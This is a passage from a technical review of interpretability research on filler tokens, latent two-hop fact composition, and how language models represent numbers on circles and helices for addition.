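Filler sometimes lowers a model's score for reasons unrelated to calculation. Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6 per cent of the multiplications with ten examples, but its score fell to zero when a list of animals followed the question, because it abandoned the short answer format and produced very long replies. Something similar may have happened to Gemini 3 Pro in Greenblatt's arithmetic test. A low score with filler is therefore poor evidence that a model can't compute at the filler positions.

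Baherwani and colleagues also examined activations in Qwen3-235B while it counted variables, a task on which animal names helped much more than Fibonacci numbers as filler. They copied the activations for animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time. Copying at any tested layer up to layer 30 recovered more than 90 per cent of the difference in accuracy, while copying at layer 70 or above recovered none of it. The result for the lowest layer is almost guaranteed, because replacing the activations there amounts to replacing the words. The decline in higher layers is more informative, because it suggests that the useful information has already moved from the filler to other positions by then. This fits the relay that Brauer and colleagues found in the middle of DeepSeek V3.

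### Gains from filler that cannot see the question

One result doesn't fit the idea that models use filler positions to work on the problem. When Qwen3-235B multiplied numbers without solved examples, adding a count as filler after the question raised its accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 per cent. Accuracy was still 60.7 per cent when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question.

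Under this block, the vectors at the filler positions are the same for every question, so they can't contain a partial product or anything else about the two numbers. The gain must come from how these fixed vectors affect the positions that produce the answer. They may draw attention away from unhelpful parts of the prompt, or the change in position may matter. Baherwani and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Shi and colleagues, who traced gains from meaningless tokens to shifts in MLP activity and reproduced the gains by changing that activity directly.

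The gain in this test is small (under four points) and comes from one model. But it recurred in another run with lower baseline accuracy, where the score rose from 41.8 per cent to 47.2 per cent with ordinary filler and to 48.8 per cent with the block in place. The result shows that a gain in accuracy alone does not establish hidden computation.

The larger gains in other models may have a different cause. Filler before the question also can't draw on the question, and it did little for Claude Opus 4.5. On multiplication, repeating the word "pause" before the question added 1.6 points, while repeating it after the question added 8.9. On arithmetic, the same filler lowered the score by 1.6 points when it came before the question and raised it by 6.7 when it came after. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 showed the same contrast, and the transplants confirm that their filler positions contain information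 specific to the question. The gains probably come from both a general effect that some prompts produce in some models and a computation that depends on the problem. Blocking attention in DeepSeek V3 during the equation task would show how much each contributes, but nobody has published that test.

### Attempts to train the skill

If models can use filler a little, training might teach them to use it well. Baherwani and colleagues tested this by first fine-tuning Qwen3-235B on filler sequences and answers from Claude Opus 4.5. The model learned to reproduce the sequences, and its accuracy improved, but it improved just as much without filler.

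They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for each correct product. The model soon developed strong preferences for certain kinds of filler. But on 10,000 test problems, the trained model scored 73.6 per cent with filler and 73.2 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 3SUM experiment gave reason to expect these failures, because its networks learned to use the dots only when other examples had the pair sums written in the corresponding places. Neither the copied sequences nor the reward specified what Qwen3-235B should compute at any position.

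In *The Temporal Residual*, Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026) provide the best evidence on serial depth. They added a second residual stream to a 4-billion-parameter model. The stream's final state at one token becomes its starting state at the next, so the model can continue the computation from one filler token at the first layer of the next. They trained this model and an ordinary version on the same written solutions, with filler replacing 25 to 90 per cent of the reasoning in each.

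Both models then had to answer immediately after a set number of filler tokens. Across six benchmarks, the model with the extra stream gained 10 points from 1,024 filler tokens, and its score on GSM8K rose from 21 to 40 per cent. The ordinary model lost about 2 points. The gain disappeared when the researchers set the carried state to zero at the filler positions. Up to 16 filler tokens had no effect, and most of the improvement came between 64 and 1,024, as expected if each token adds a small step. The comparison rests on a single training run, but it separates the effects of extra width and extra depth more clearly than any other experiment on a pretrained model.

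Researchers have had more success with tokens that they introduce earlier in training or that the model chooses itself. Pause tokens are filler tokens that developers add to the vocabulary. According to Brauer and colleagues, Sachin Goyal and colleagues found gains on a range of benchmarks when pause tokens were used throughout pretraining, but mixed results when they were used only in fine-tuning.

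*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) confirms the second part. Qwen3-8B fine-tuned with pause tokens solved 78.6 per cent of a set of MATH problems, compared with 82.4 per cent for the original model. The comparison puts the pause-token version at a disadvantage, though, because it wrote only 142 tokens per problem, while the original wrote about 1,200.

The same researchers trained the model to write a short sequence from 64 new, meaningless tokens instead. During part of the training, these tokens had access to a written solution, but the answer could use that solution only through them. The model reached 90.8 per cent with 144 tokens per problem, close to the 92.6 per cent it reached with 1,671 tokens after comparable training on ordinary reasoning. The model generates a different sequence for each problem, so each token can carry a result back to the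 first layer, as a written step does, which means these are not filler tokens in the sense used here.

Pause tokens can also help for a reason unrelated to computation at test time. In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) inserted pauses into written solutions during fine-tuning, without training the model to produce them. At the end of a reasoning step, the network normally has to predict the first word of the next step. A pause there removes that requirement, and they found that the vector at that point then held more information about later steps. The model also forgot less of what it had learned in pretraining. With ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 51.4 per cent accuracy on mathematics. Pauses between steps raised this to 53.9 per cent, while the same number of pauses between question and solution, where filler normally goes,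 lowered it to 50.5 per cent.

### How the predictions of 2024 turned out

The prediction that larger models may start to benefit from filler tokens held. Pfau and colleagues were right that the null results of 2023 did not reveal a limit of the transformer architecture. However, size alone doesn't determine whether a model benefits, since some very large models gain little or nothing.

The 3SUM finding that models need suitable demonstrations to use filler tokens is the one that most clearly failed to transfer. Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 can use filler even though, as far as is publicly known, no developer trained them on filler with matching partial results. The small networks in the 3SUM experiment began with random weights and had to learn the task and the use of filler dots together. A pretrained model can already, for example, recall Mozart's age and add 93, and only has to do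 some of that work at other token positions. Pretraining may encourage this, because it adjusts what a model computes at each token to help predict all later tokens, not just the next one.

Pfau and colleagues had also allowed that ordinary text might contain enough demonstrations of parallel solutions. Nobody has looked for such demonstrations in pretraining data or varied their number. The results therefore show that models don't need deliberate supervision to use filler tokens, but they don't show what the models learn from. The related prediction that even the models of 2024 would benefit from being trained to split problems into parallel parts also remains untested. The failed attempts with Qwen3-235B didn't include such training.

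**Training on written reasoning is a poor way to teach models to use filler tokens.** Work by Cai and colleagues supports this. Their ordinary model learned nothing useful from solutions in which filler replaced some of the steps, while the version with a carried state learned from the same data. We would expect this if the difficulty lies in the serial structure of written reasoning, where each step depends on the last, rather than in the absence of words.

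One prediction from the 3SUM experiment was that adding integers is too simple to show a benefit from filler tokens, but that tasks in natural language might be complex enough. Large models do gain from filler on several kinds of arithmetic, including some of their biggest gains. These tasks involve more than one plain addition, so they don't refute the prediction in its narrowest form, but it pointed researchers away from arithmetic, where filler helps. The prediction about natural language has modest support from the letter task, which involves no arithmetic and on which DeepSeek V3 gained nine points.

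Filler helps with independent parts of a task, but it helped these models more on serial equations. A model can recall two atomic numbers in parallel, and the transplants show that it does so at separate dots. DeepSeek V3 gained only 3 points from filler on this task, compared with 30 on the equations, where each step depends on the one before. Kimi K2 gained 8 and 18 points. Pfau and colleagues expected filler to help because it lets a network examine many combinations at once. In these models, it seems to help at least as much by making a short serial computation more reliable, an effect the 3SUM experiment did not suggest.

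**Filler cannot replace written steps on problems outside TC0.** The experiment with the carried state is consistent with this, but no study has tested it directly in a large model. The equations have four steps and the arithmetic problems at most seven, few enough for a network with dozens of layers to handle. A direct test would have a model track the five cups through increasingly long series of shuffles, with and without filler. If TC0 and NC1 differ, filler may extend the length at which the model fails, but no polynomial number of filler tokens will remove the limit.

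## Do small-model results on combining two facts hold in large models?

Large models, like small ones, tend to combine two facts by looking up the first in lower layers and the second in higher ones. They also share the small models' main weakness, which is that they often can't combine facts they have only seen separately. In large models, however, this weakness depends heavily on how they learned the facts, and a frontier model has answered almost half of a set of hard questions that require combining facts without writing out intermediate steps.

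### Two lookups in one pass

"When was Barack's wife born?" is a two-hop question. Unless a model has stored the answer directly, it needs to know that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. Researchers call Michelle the bridge entity because she connects the two facts, though the question doesn't name her.

A model that must answer immediately has to look up both facts in a single forward pass. Earlier research suggests that transformers store a fact mainly in the MLPs of a few neighbouring layers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) explains that the order of those layers then matters. For example, when the question is what year Barack Obama's wife was born, layer 10 might identify her as Michelle, and a higher layer can then find 1964. But if the fact about Barack is in layer 20 and the fact about Michelle is in layer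 10, the model identifies Michelle too late to look up her birth year, because information only moves up through the layers. Chain of thought avoids this problem because the model writes "Michelle" and then processes the name as input, starting from the first layer.

If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by chance. So if bad ordering were the only cause of errors, accuracy would still be near 50 per cent, or higher if the model stores some facts in several places.

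### A small transformer and 40,000 invented facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small transformer can learn to combine facts in this way. They generated 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random facts, such as "entity A, relation R, entity B". They built two-hop facts from 95 per cent of these facts and included some of the two-hop facts in the training data. The other 5 per cent appeared in training only as single facts. The network had eight layers and received each entity and relation as one token.

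When the training data contained about seven two-hop facts for every single fact, the network fitted that data after about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, it scored at most 9.2 per cent on new combinations of facts it had seen in other combinations. Its score on these approached 100 per cent only after about 50 times as many steps, an example of grokking. On combinations of facts it had seen only on their own, it scored zero even after 2 million steps.

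The need for long training depended on the ratio of two-hop facts to single facts in the data. With 18 two-hop facts for every single fact, the network reached 96.7 per cent accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at a constant ratio did not have this effect. The failure on facts seen only singly persisted at every ratio and in larger networks.

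### Why the network needs two copies of a fact

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching to find out how the trained network works. For an input such as "Barack, wife, born", the lower layers look up Barack's wife, so by layer 5 the vector at "wife" encodes Michelle, while the vector at "born" still encodes the relation "born". The upper layers use both vectors to look up Michelle's birth year, 1964. Patching showed that when the network had just fitted its training data, the answer depended only weakly on the vector at "wife", so the network had apparently memorised most of the two-hop answers. Later in training, the answer depended much more strongly on that vector.

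The lower layers store the fact that Michelle was born in 1964, but the upper layers need their own copy because the network can't go back to a lower layer. Training encourages the network to store a second copy only if the fact sometimes comes second in a two-hop example. When Wang and colleagues tested facts that had appeared only individually in training, the lower layers still found the bridge entity, but the upper layers didn't have the second fact stored.

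A second task, comparing two entities by an attribute such as age, supports this explanation. The network can look up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. It succeeded even on facts that had not appeared in any training comparison. Sharing weights between layers, which makes the same stored facts available twice, also improved two-hop accuracy on facts that had appeared in training only individually.

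Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, describe a related limit in terms of the training data. They trained small networks on random two-step functions and never showed the intermediate value. In the example's terms, a network can learn that "Barack's wife" and "Malia's mother" are interchangeable if both lead to the same answers in several shared contexts. It can then apply an answer it has seen for one to the other. The more shared contexts the training data contained, the sooner the network got a new case right. If no chain of such substitutions connected a new case to a training example, accuracy stayed at chance. The amount of data needed followed the same law in networks from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so at least in that range, using a larger network doesn't remove the limit.

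### The order of lookups in pretrained models

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for both lookups in three LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One of their 45,595 prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They used the logit lens to check whether Stevie Wonder, the singer of "Superstition", scored higher with this prompt than with one about the singer of "Thriller". The intermediate answer scored higher with the original prompt in about 70 per cent of such comparisons, where chance would give 50.

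To test the second lookup, the researchers artificially raised Stevie Wonder's score. In 60 per cent of cases, this brought the model's prediction closer to its prediction when the prompt named him. Both effects occurred together in about 40 per cent of cases, compared with a chance baseline of 25 per cent. Exceeding this baseline isn't evidence that the lookups are linked, because two unrelated effects with rates of 70 and 60 per cent would coincide 42 per cent of the time. The results varied widely by question type. In up to 23 per cent of the 52 types, the evidence for both lookups was present in more than 80 per cent of prompts.

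Larger models did better on the first lookup but not on the second. Wang and colleagues suggest that their circuit explains this, since only the second lookup needs an extra copy of the fact.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, established the order of the lookups more directly. They took a vector from the middle of a model and inserted it into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe an entity in words. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8, at the end of its description in the question. The answer first appeared around layer 17, at the last word of the prompt. All six models tested showed the same order, although they could read the bridge entity with this method in only 46 to 75 per cent of correctly answered questions.

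They then examined questions that a model got wrong although it could recall each fact on its own. They copied a vector from a higher layer into a lower layer at the same position and let the model continue, so that the lower layers processed it again. Depending on the model and the position, this "back-patching" could correct 32 to 66 per cent of the errors. One would expect this if the lower layers store facts that the upper layers lack.

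These percentages are an upper limit on what the method could achieve in practice, because Biran and colleagues counted an error as corrected if any choice of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers offers 496 choices, so some successes may be due to chance. Still, the percentages and the order of the lookups together are good evidence that the mechanism in the small network also occurs in models trained on ordinary text.

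### Large models taught invented facts

To test directly for the failure to combine two facts, Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 pairs of facts about fictional people, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, the training data also included a two-hop question, which requires both facts, and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, in separate documents and 30 different wordings.

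The four models learned the single facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without those steps, all four scored at chance on the 243 test pairs. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could examine assigned the right answer barely more probability than an answer picked at random from the test set.

Wang and colleagues' network had failed under nearly the same conditions. Its training data also included some facts in combination but the tested facts only individually. The failure therefore transfers to large pretrained models, at least when they learn the facts in fine-tuning.

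The explanation that the upper layers lack a copy of the second fact transfers less well. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to store the first fact of each pair in the lower layers and the second in higher ones. This should have worked if the missing copy were the only problem, but the model still failed. They also rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity internally at the right point, which it learned to do for the training questions but not for new ones.

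Other ways of presenting the facts worked better:

| First fact | Second fact | Where the model met them | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| invented | invented | separate training documents | chance |
| invented | invented | same training document | above chance |
| invented | invented | same prompt, no fine-tuning | above chance |
| invented | real | fine-tuning and pretraining | about 20% |

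A model's success at combining facts from the same document is weak evidence that it performs two lookups. Balesni and colleagues point out that a document that mentions Russ and later Showing can teach the model a direct link between them. When they separated the two facts with facts about ten other couples, accuracy fell back to chance, although the model still assigned higher probability to the right answers than to random ones.

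If both facts are in the prompt, the model can use attention to retrieve them instead of recalling them from its MLPs. Combining them is still difficult for models with limited training. On the birth-year questions described earlier, only the largest models that Allen-Zhu pretrained, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, began to do better than guessing. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

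The mixed condition, which combines an invented fact with a real one, is the most informative. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model recalled almost all the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, and it answered about 20 per cent of the combined questions correctly. No text could have contained these combinations, so the model must have worked them out.

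Wang and colleagues' circuit may explain why a real second fact helps. Ordinary text often refers to a programming language indirectly and then mentions something about it, so pretraining may have placed a copy of such facts in the upper layers. Pretraining included no such text about Hay's birthplace. If this explanation is right, combining a real first fact with an invented second one should be much harder, but Balesni and colleagues didn't test that combination.

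Another proposed explanation is that, in training, the model learns to produce a name, such as "Hay", as the answer to one question and to read it in another. The vector that makes the model output the name may not have the right form for looking up facts about that person. Written reasoning removes this mismatch because the model outputs the name and then reads it like any other word.

### The same facts taught differently

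*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) provides evidence for this second explanation. It introduces a training method called LEGIBLE, which aims to store a new fact so that the bridge entity has the same internal representation as when the original model reads its name. The paper tests the method on Balesni and colleagues' mixed benchmark, with 1,380 questions that combine an invented fact and a real one.

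Without written steps, ordinary fine-tuning gave 17 per cent accuracy, close to the original result, and LEGIBLE gave 49 per cent. Even when the question named the real entity directly, the model answered only 67 per cent correctly. LEGIBLE therefore reached about three quarters of that ceiling, compared with a quarter for ordinary fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 11 to 41 per cent, with a ceiling of 66. The two extra training objectives that Balesni and colleagues had tried gave 9 to 20 per cent in that model.

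Each comparison held the number of layers and the real facts constant, so most of the failure under ordinary fine-tuning came from how the model had learned the invented fact, not from an inability to perform two lookups in one pass. The benchmark always uses one real fact, so it doesn't test whether the method also lets a model combine two invented facts from separate documents.

This is a general problem for experiments with invented facts, because they test the teaching method along with the model. When a model fails, the cause is unclear until someone varies how it learned the facts, though a success such as the Scala result is hard to dispute. Balesni and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their results and warn against "spurious failures" in artificial set-ups.

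### Have the models seen the combination before?

If a test uses real facts, the answer may have appeared in the model's training data. For example, to find the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model should first identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. But many texts about the song mention Ono, so the model could link her to the song without identifying Lennon.

Biran and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by dropping any question where the model also gave the right answer to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". This filter removes popular guesses and simple associations, but it doesn't show whether the model has memorised the answer to the complete question. Balesni and colleagues used the same filter when they tested 19 commercial and open models on real facts. Many of these models scored zero in most question categories when they had to answer immediately.

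Memorisation probably accounts for much of the success that remains. According to Pan and colleagues, Yang and others found in 2025 that accuracy fell to nearly a third when they removed questions with direct shortcuts. The same work found that models form an internal representation of the bridge entity when they combine facts but not when they use a shortcut. Balesni and colleagues cite work by Jack Lindsey and others, who found circuits for both true two-hop reasoning and shortcuts in a single model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

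Tests on familiar real facts are thus likely to overstate the ability, while tests on invented facts are likely to understate it.

### Unrelated facts in frontier models

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) reduced both problems by combining unrelated real facts. One question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium's atomic number is 37, so the answer is the 1937 winner, Roger Martin du Gard. Few texts are likely to connect him with rubidium.

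Greenblatt also chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5 per cent. Lack of knowledge was not a serious obstacle, since Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 99.7 per cent of the single-hop questions, and 96.8 per cent of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

Without written steps, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46 per cent of the two-hop questions and 18 per cent of the three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 17 and 5 per cent. Filler tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores to 60 and 34 per cent. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7 and 3.9 per cent even with its best prompt format. Models have become better at combining facts without written steps, though not with every release, since Opus 4 scored higher than the newer Opus 4.5.

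The Gemini figures are somewhat less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of each reply, limited replies to 20 tokens and counted any with visible reasoning as wrong. Hidden reasoning could still have inflated the scores, but Greenblatt puts the chance of a large overestimate at slightly under 10 per cent. Gemini's near-chance score on four-hop questions supports this, since hidden reasoning should have raised that score too.

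If each connection between facts succeeded 46 per cent of the time, Gemini 3 Pro should answer about 21 per cent of three-hop questions, and it answered 18 per cent. With filler, the same calculation predicts 36 per cent, and the model scored 34. For four hops with filler, it predicts about 22 per cent, but every model scored at or near chance. Errors at each connection therefore don't seem to explain the drop at four hops, though the comparison is rough because the questions differ in more than the number of hops.

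The model may run out of layers in which it can recall facts. In a further test by Greenblatt, the prompt contained tables with all the facts needed, so the model only had to match entries. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, Opus 4.5, without writing out any steps, solved every two-hop and three-hop problem and more than 75 per cent of the four-hop problems. It therefore has enough layers to follow a chain of four matches, and the difficulty seems to lie in recalling each fact from memory in time to recall the next.

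Large models are also better at recalling facts independently than in sequence, as the small network's success at comparison would suggest. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 86.7 per cent of questions that asked for the sum of two facts, against 46 per cent of two-hop questions. The two sets used different facts, so not all of the gap comes from the order of the lookups. But Greenblatt found that on longer questions, too, models were better at adding the answers to several separate questions than at following a chain with the same number of hops.

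## Do large models add numbers the way small models do modular addition?

Large models add numbers only partly the way small models do modular addition. They represent numbers on circles, as the small models do, and build a matching representation of the sum. But nobody has fully shown how they combine the two numbers, and their circles follow the decimal system whatever the question asks. For example, Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February.

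### Adding by rotation

The method that Nanda and colleagues found in their one-layer network works much like a clock face when the modulus is 12. Each number becomes an angle, with 30 degrees per hour, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60. The number at 60 degrees is 2, which is also the remainder when 8 + 6 is divided by 12.

The network's vectors contain coordinates, not angles. A point at angle A has the coordinates cos A and sin A, and two school formulas give the coordinates of the combined angle:

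cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

The coordinates of 8 are (−0.5, −0.87) and those of 6 are (−1, 0). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60 degrees.

The network then gives every possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the computed point. The right answer, 2, scores 1.00, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours would score 0.998, so a little noise could change the answer. The network therefore uses several circles with different frequencies. At frequency 5, for example, each hour covers 150 degrees instead of 30, which puts neighbouring numbers far apart. The table shows the scores for 8 + 6 with three frequencies.

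| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

Each circle alone leaves some wrong answers close to the right one, but only the right answer does well on all three.

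The network that learned addition modulo 113 used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When Nanda and colleagues removed these frequencies, its accuracy fell to chance. A formula that adds up five cosines, one for each frequency, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores.

### The Pizza algorithm

The two formulas multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Attention can compute these products because its weights depend on the tokens. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock and asked what a network does when attention can't multiply. They trained networks on addition modulo 59 and held the attention weights constant in some of them.

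Those networks still placed numbers on circles, but they averaged the two points instead of adding the angles. On a clock face, the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies towards 7, as does the midpoint between 9 and 5. The midpoints of 0 and 2 and of 11 and 3 lie towards 1, on the opposite side. All four pairs sum to 2 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on a single line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the regions around these lines look like pizza slices. Finding the right slice requires only absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute.

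This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. On a clock face, 10 and 4 have the same midpoint as 9 and 3, although the answers are 2 and 0. Zhong and colleagues' network compensated by using several circles. It got 33 per cent of sums right with only one of them and 91 per cent with three, while a Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

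The weakness can also be used to test which algorithm a network uses, because the score of the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. For each circle in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with different attention strengths. Strong attention usually led to the Clock and weak attention to the Pizza, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers met the study's strict criterion for circles. The others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Many of these networks had weakened attention, so the percentages don't describe ordinary transformers.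 Still, the results gave little reason to expect that a model with dozens of layers would use circles.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. This algorithm is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. Similarly, each frequency in the table above gives partial information about the answer, and the frequencies must be combined to identify it.

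### Why circles form during training

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how training produces these waves in an even simpler network, which had two fully connected layers, 512 neurons and no attention, and learned addition modulo 23. Before training, each neuron responds to a random mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. All of them grow during training, but a frequency grows faster if it starts out strong and if the neuron's input and output waves are already well aligned. One frequency soon outgrows the rest, so each neuron ends up with a single wave. Its frequency varies randomly from neuron to neuron, so a network with enough neurons covers all 11.

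A single neuron gives a very noisy answer, but across the whole network the errors largely cancel because the neurons' waves have evenly spread starting points. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, and proved it for an idealised version of the network. The right answer gets the highest score, but peaks half as high remain at double each of the two input numbers.

Even the shape of the waves can differ. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) found input weights that jump between two values in a square wave instead of following a smooth curve. In 128-neuron networks that Swaroop built by hand, square input waves gave 80 per cent accuracy and smooth ones gave 75 per cent. Swaroop attributes the square shape to ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative values to zero. But He and colleagues also used ReLU and found smooth waves, so other settings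 must matter too.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found circles in how three models trained on ordinary text represent numbers, although ordinary addition doesn't wrap around and so creates no obvious need for them. The models were GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They were tested on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 and Llama 98.0. Each number from 0 to 99 is a single token in all three models, as numbers are in the small networks.

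GPT-J's vectors for numbers contain waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and a component that rises steadily with the number's size. A circle combined with a straight line gives a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled each number as a position on each of four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on one line. They included the period of 100 partly because it was strong in the data and partly because people count in tens.

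For the number 37, the pointer on the circle of period 10 is at 7, which is the last digit. The circle of period 2 shows that the number is odd, and the circle of period 5 gives the remainder after division by 5, which is 2. The circle of period 100 and the line give the approximate size.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers patched in the fitted helix for a different first number and measured how much the score of the corresponding new answer rose. The table gives the largest rise at any layer. For comparison, it also gives results for the complete original vector, the main directions in which the vectors vary (found by principal component analysis, or PCA), and a polynomial curve.

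| Task | Complete vector | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix had 86 per cent of the effect of the complete vector for addition and 95 per cent for subtraction. It did worse than PCA on division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation, so the model probably uses information about numbers for those tasks that the helix leaves out.

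The result for addition also passed several checks. A helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers worked for the other 20 per cent. One fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no effect, which shows that the formula can't fit just anything. When the researchers deleted the helix from the vectors, GPT-J did about as badly as when they deleted the vectors entirely.

Representing numbers on circles may protect the model against noise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line very closely to GPT-J's number vectors and tried to add numbers using only their positions on that line. They got less than 20 per cent of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J gets more than 80 per cent. A small error in position is enough to confuse 57 with 58 on a long line, but not on a circle that separates odd from even numbers.

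### From the two numbers to the answer in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark patched individual parts of GPT-J, which has 28 layers, to find out what each contributes. They describe four stages:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token, the equals sign.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
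4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn the sum's helix into scores for the possible answers.

Relatively few of the model's components carry out this computation. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads had 84 per cent of the effect of patching all of them, and patching 11 of the 28 MLPs had 95 per cent of the effect of patching all 28. About 1 per cent of the neurons were enough for the model to answer 80 per cent of the prompts correctly. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When the researchers replaced the real inputs with values from a formula made of such waves, the model kept about three quarters of its performance.

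They suspect that in the third stage, the critical one, the MLPs use the same trigonometric formulas as the Clock, but they could not isolate that calculation. A helix for the sum is not enough to show this, because a Pizza network also produces a point at the angle of the sum, though the point lies closer to the centre when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. Zhong and colleagues' test of whether the right answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs could help distinguish the two methods in GPT-J.

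So the evidence for GPT-J does not fully support the name "the Clock." The evidence is weaker still for Llama-3.1-8B, because the helix for the sum had less effect in that model. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may combine several methods, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design.

GPT-J's errors fit the idea of circles. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 46 per cent were 10 too low and 28 per cent were 10 too high. These answers share a position with the correct answer on the circle of period 10. The researchers found that answers 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits required a carry, which is evidence against a mistake in carrying the one. They think the errors more likely arise in the last stage, where the model turns the helix into an answer.

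### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8B and 70B Llama 3 models, and concluded that such models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of an algorithm.

Their running example is 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, one neuron in layer 24 is active whenever the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron raises the scores of many wrong answers too, but 158 gets a small increase from every neuron whose pattern applies, so it ends up with the highest total.

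The researchers first used patching to find the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic. These parts reproduced 96 per cent of the model's performance. In the later layers' MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough. They then compared each neuron's activity with a list of simple rules and found a match for 91 per cent of the important neurons.

They also tested whether the model's answers depend on these rules. Accuracy was 95 per cent before any neurons were switched off. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered it by an average of 29 points on problems to which that rule applied, and by less on other problems. A partial drop makes sense because every answer relies on several rules at once. Switching off neurons from all the rules relevant to a problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number from irrelevant rules.

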